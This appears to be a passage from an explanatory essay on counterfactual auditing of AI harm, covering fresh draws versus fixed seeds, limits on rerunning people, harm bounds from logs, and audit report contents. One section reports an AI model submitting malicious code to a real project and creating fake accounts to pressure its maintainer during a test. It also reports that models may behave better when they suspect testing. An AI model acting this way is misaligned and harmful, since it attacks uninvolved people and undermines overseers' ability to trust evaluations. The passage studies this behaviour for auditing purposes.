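Simulations of physical systems have a similar problem. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes two models of a robot that match on everything visible but infer different hidden friction or contact forces for a particular run. When the auditor changes the robot's action and keeps the hidden forces fixed, the models can predict different outcomes because each uses the forces it inferred.

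### When fresh draws are the right comparison

Beckers gives a reason to prefer fresh draws. He treats a language model as causally complete, so its potential outputs are independent once the inputs are fixed. On his account, the harm of the new prompt is therefore 0.1.

Auditors therefore don't need the original random draws. They can run each question many times with both prompts, multiply the new prompt's unsafe rate by the old prompt's safe rate for each question, and then average the results. Multiplying the overall rates instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all questions get unsafe answers 40% of the time with the new prompt and always with the old one, while the other half never get unsafe answers. The overall unsafe rates are again 20% and 50%, so multiplying the overall rates would give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The harm is actually 0, because the old prompt never gives safe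 answers to the questions that can get unsafe answers with the new one.

A developer debugging a program may reasonably prefer to keep the random draws, because they want to know what this program would have printed with this seed (the number that starts its random generator). Rerunning the program gives an exact answer. That answer is less useful for deciding whether a prompt harmed a user, because it can depend on details like the order of the list.

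Auditors can also use replays to answer questions that don't involve a coupling. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

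That is an interventional result, so it doesn't show whether the information would have prevented the attack in July. Suppose the model attacked in 30% of replays (an invented figure), whether or not it received the information. With fresh draws, a rerun with the information would have a 70% chance of no attack, but so would a rerun with nothing changed. An auditor who reports a figure like this should therefore also report the result of rerunning the case unchanged.

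Replays may also misrepresent how a model behaves in real use. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could partly be a response to the test.

### People cannot be rerun

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual realizable if someone can physically sample it. Auditors could do this by changing a car's colour in video footage, and the same approach works for some other systems.

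Suppose a company uses an AI model and a human recruiter to screen job applications. An auditor can change the name on the copy the model reads and leave the recruiter's copy unchanged. This samples what happens when the changed name affects only the model. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* stresses that researchers must state which interventions of this kind they can perform, because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined but impossible to sample.

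The rule that a case can go through each process only once applies only partly to software, because an auditor can copy a program and restore its earlier state but can't do the same for the people it affects. An auditor can find out what a chatbot would have told a user under a different prompt, but not how the user would have responded, because the user has already read the original answer and acted on it. The auditor can rerun the conversation with a simulated user, but the result then depends on how well the simulator captures the real one.

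Auditors can still narrow the bounds on harm to people by combining reruns with logs. Suppose a hospital installs a new version of its prescription checker, and 20% of cases end in a medication error with either version. Given only these rates, the switch could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients.

Both versions are deterministic, so the auditor runs the old one on 1,000 cases that the new one handled. The advice is identical in 940 of them. If the checker affects patients only through its advice, the switch made no difference to those patients. In the other 60 cases, the log records 15 medication errors. The switch could have harmed only these 15 patients, so the upper bound on harm falls from 20% to 1.5%. Whether it harmed any of them depends on what their doctors would have done with the old advice, which the auditor can't rerun.

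### What an audit report should state

An audit report should let readers see how much of each result comes from the data and how much from the auditor's choices. It should state the quantity, the default action, the assumptions, the bounds and the auditor's access. The table shows what this could look like for the treatment log and for the chatbot's new prompt, assuming the auditor measured the chatbot's error rates precisely.

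| Item | Treatment log | Chatbot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of patients who would recover untreated but not treated | Share of answers to the question that are unsafe with the new prompt but would have been safe with the old one |
| Default action | No treatment | The old prompt |
| Assumptions | Accurate records; strong ignorability; one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery | Accurate grading; the same model and settings in every run |
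| Bounds | 0 to 20%, with a sampling error of 2.5 points at the upper end | 0 to 20% across all couplings; 10% with fresh draws |
| Access | Logs only; no randomisation or reruns | Reruns of the model, but not of its users |
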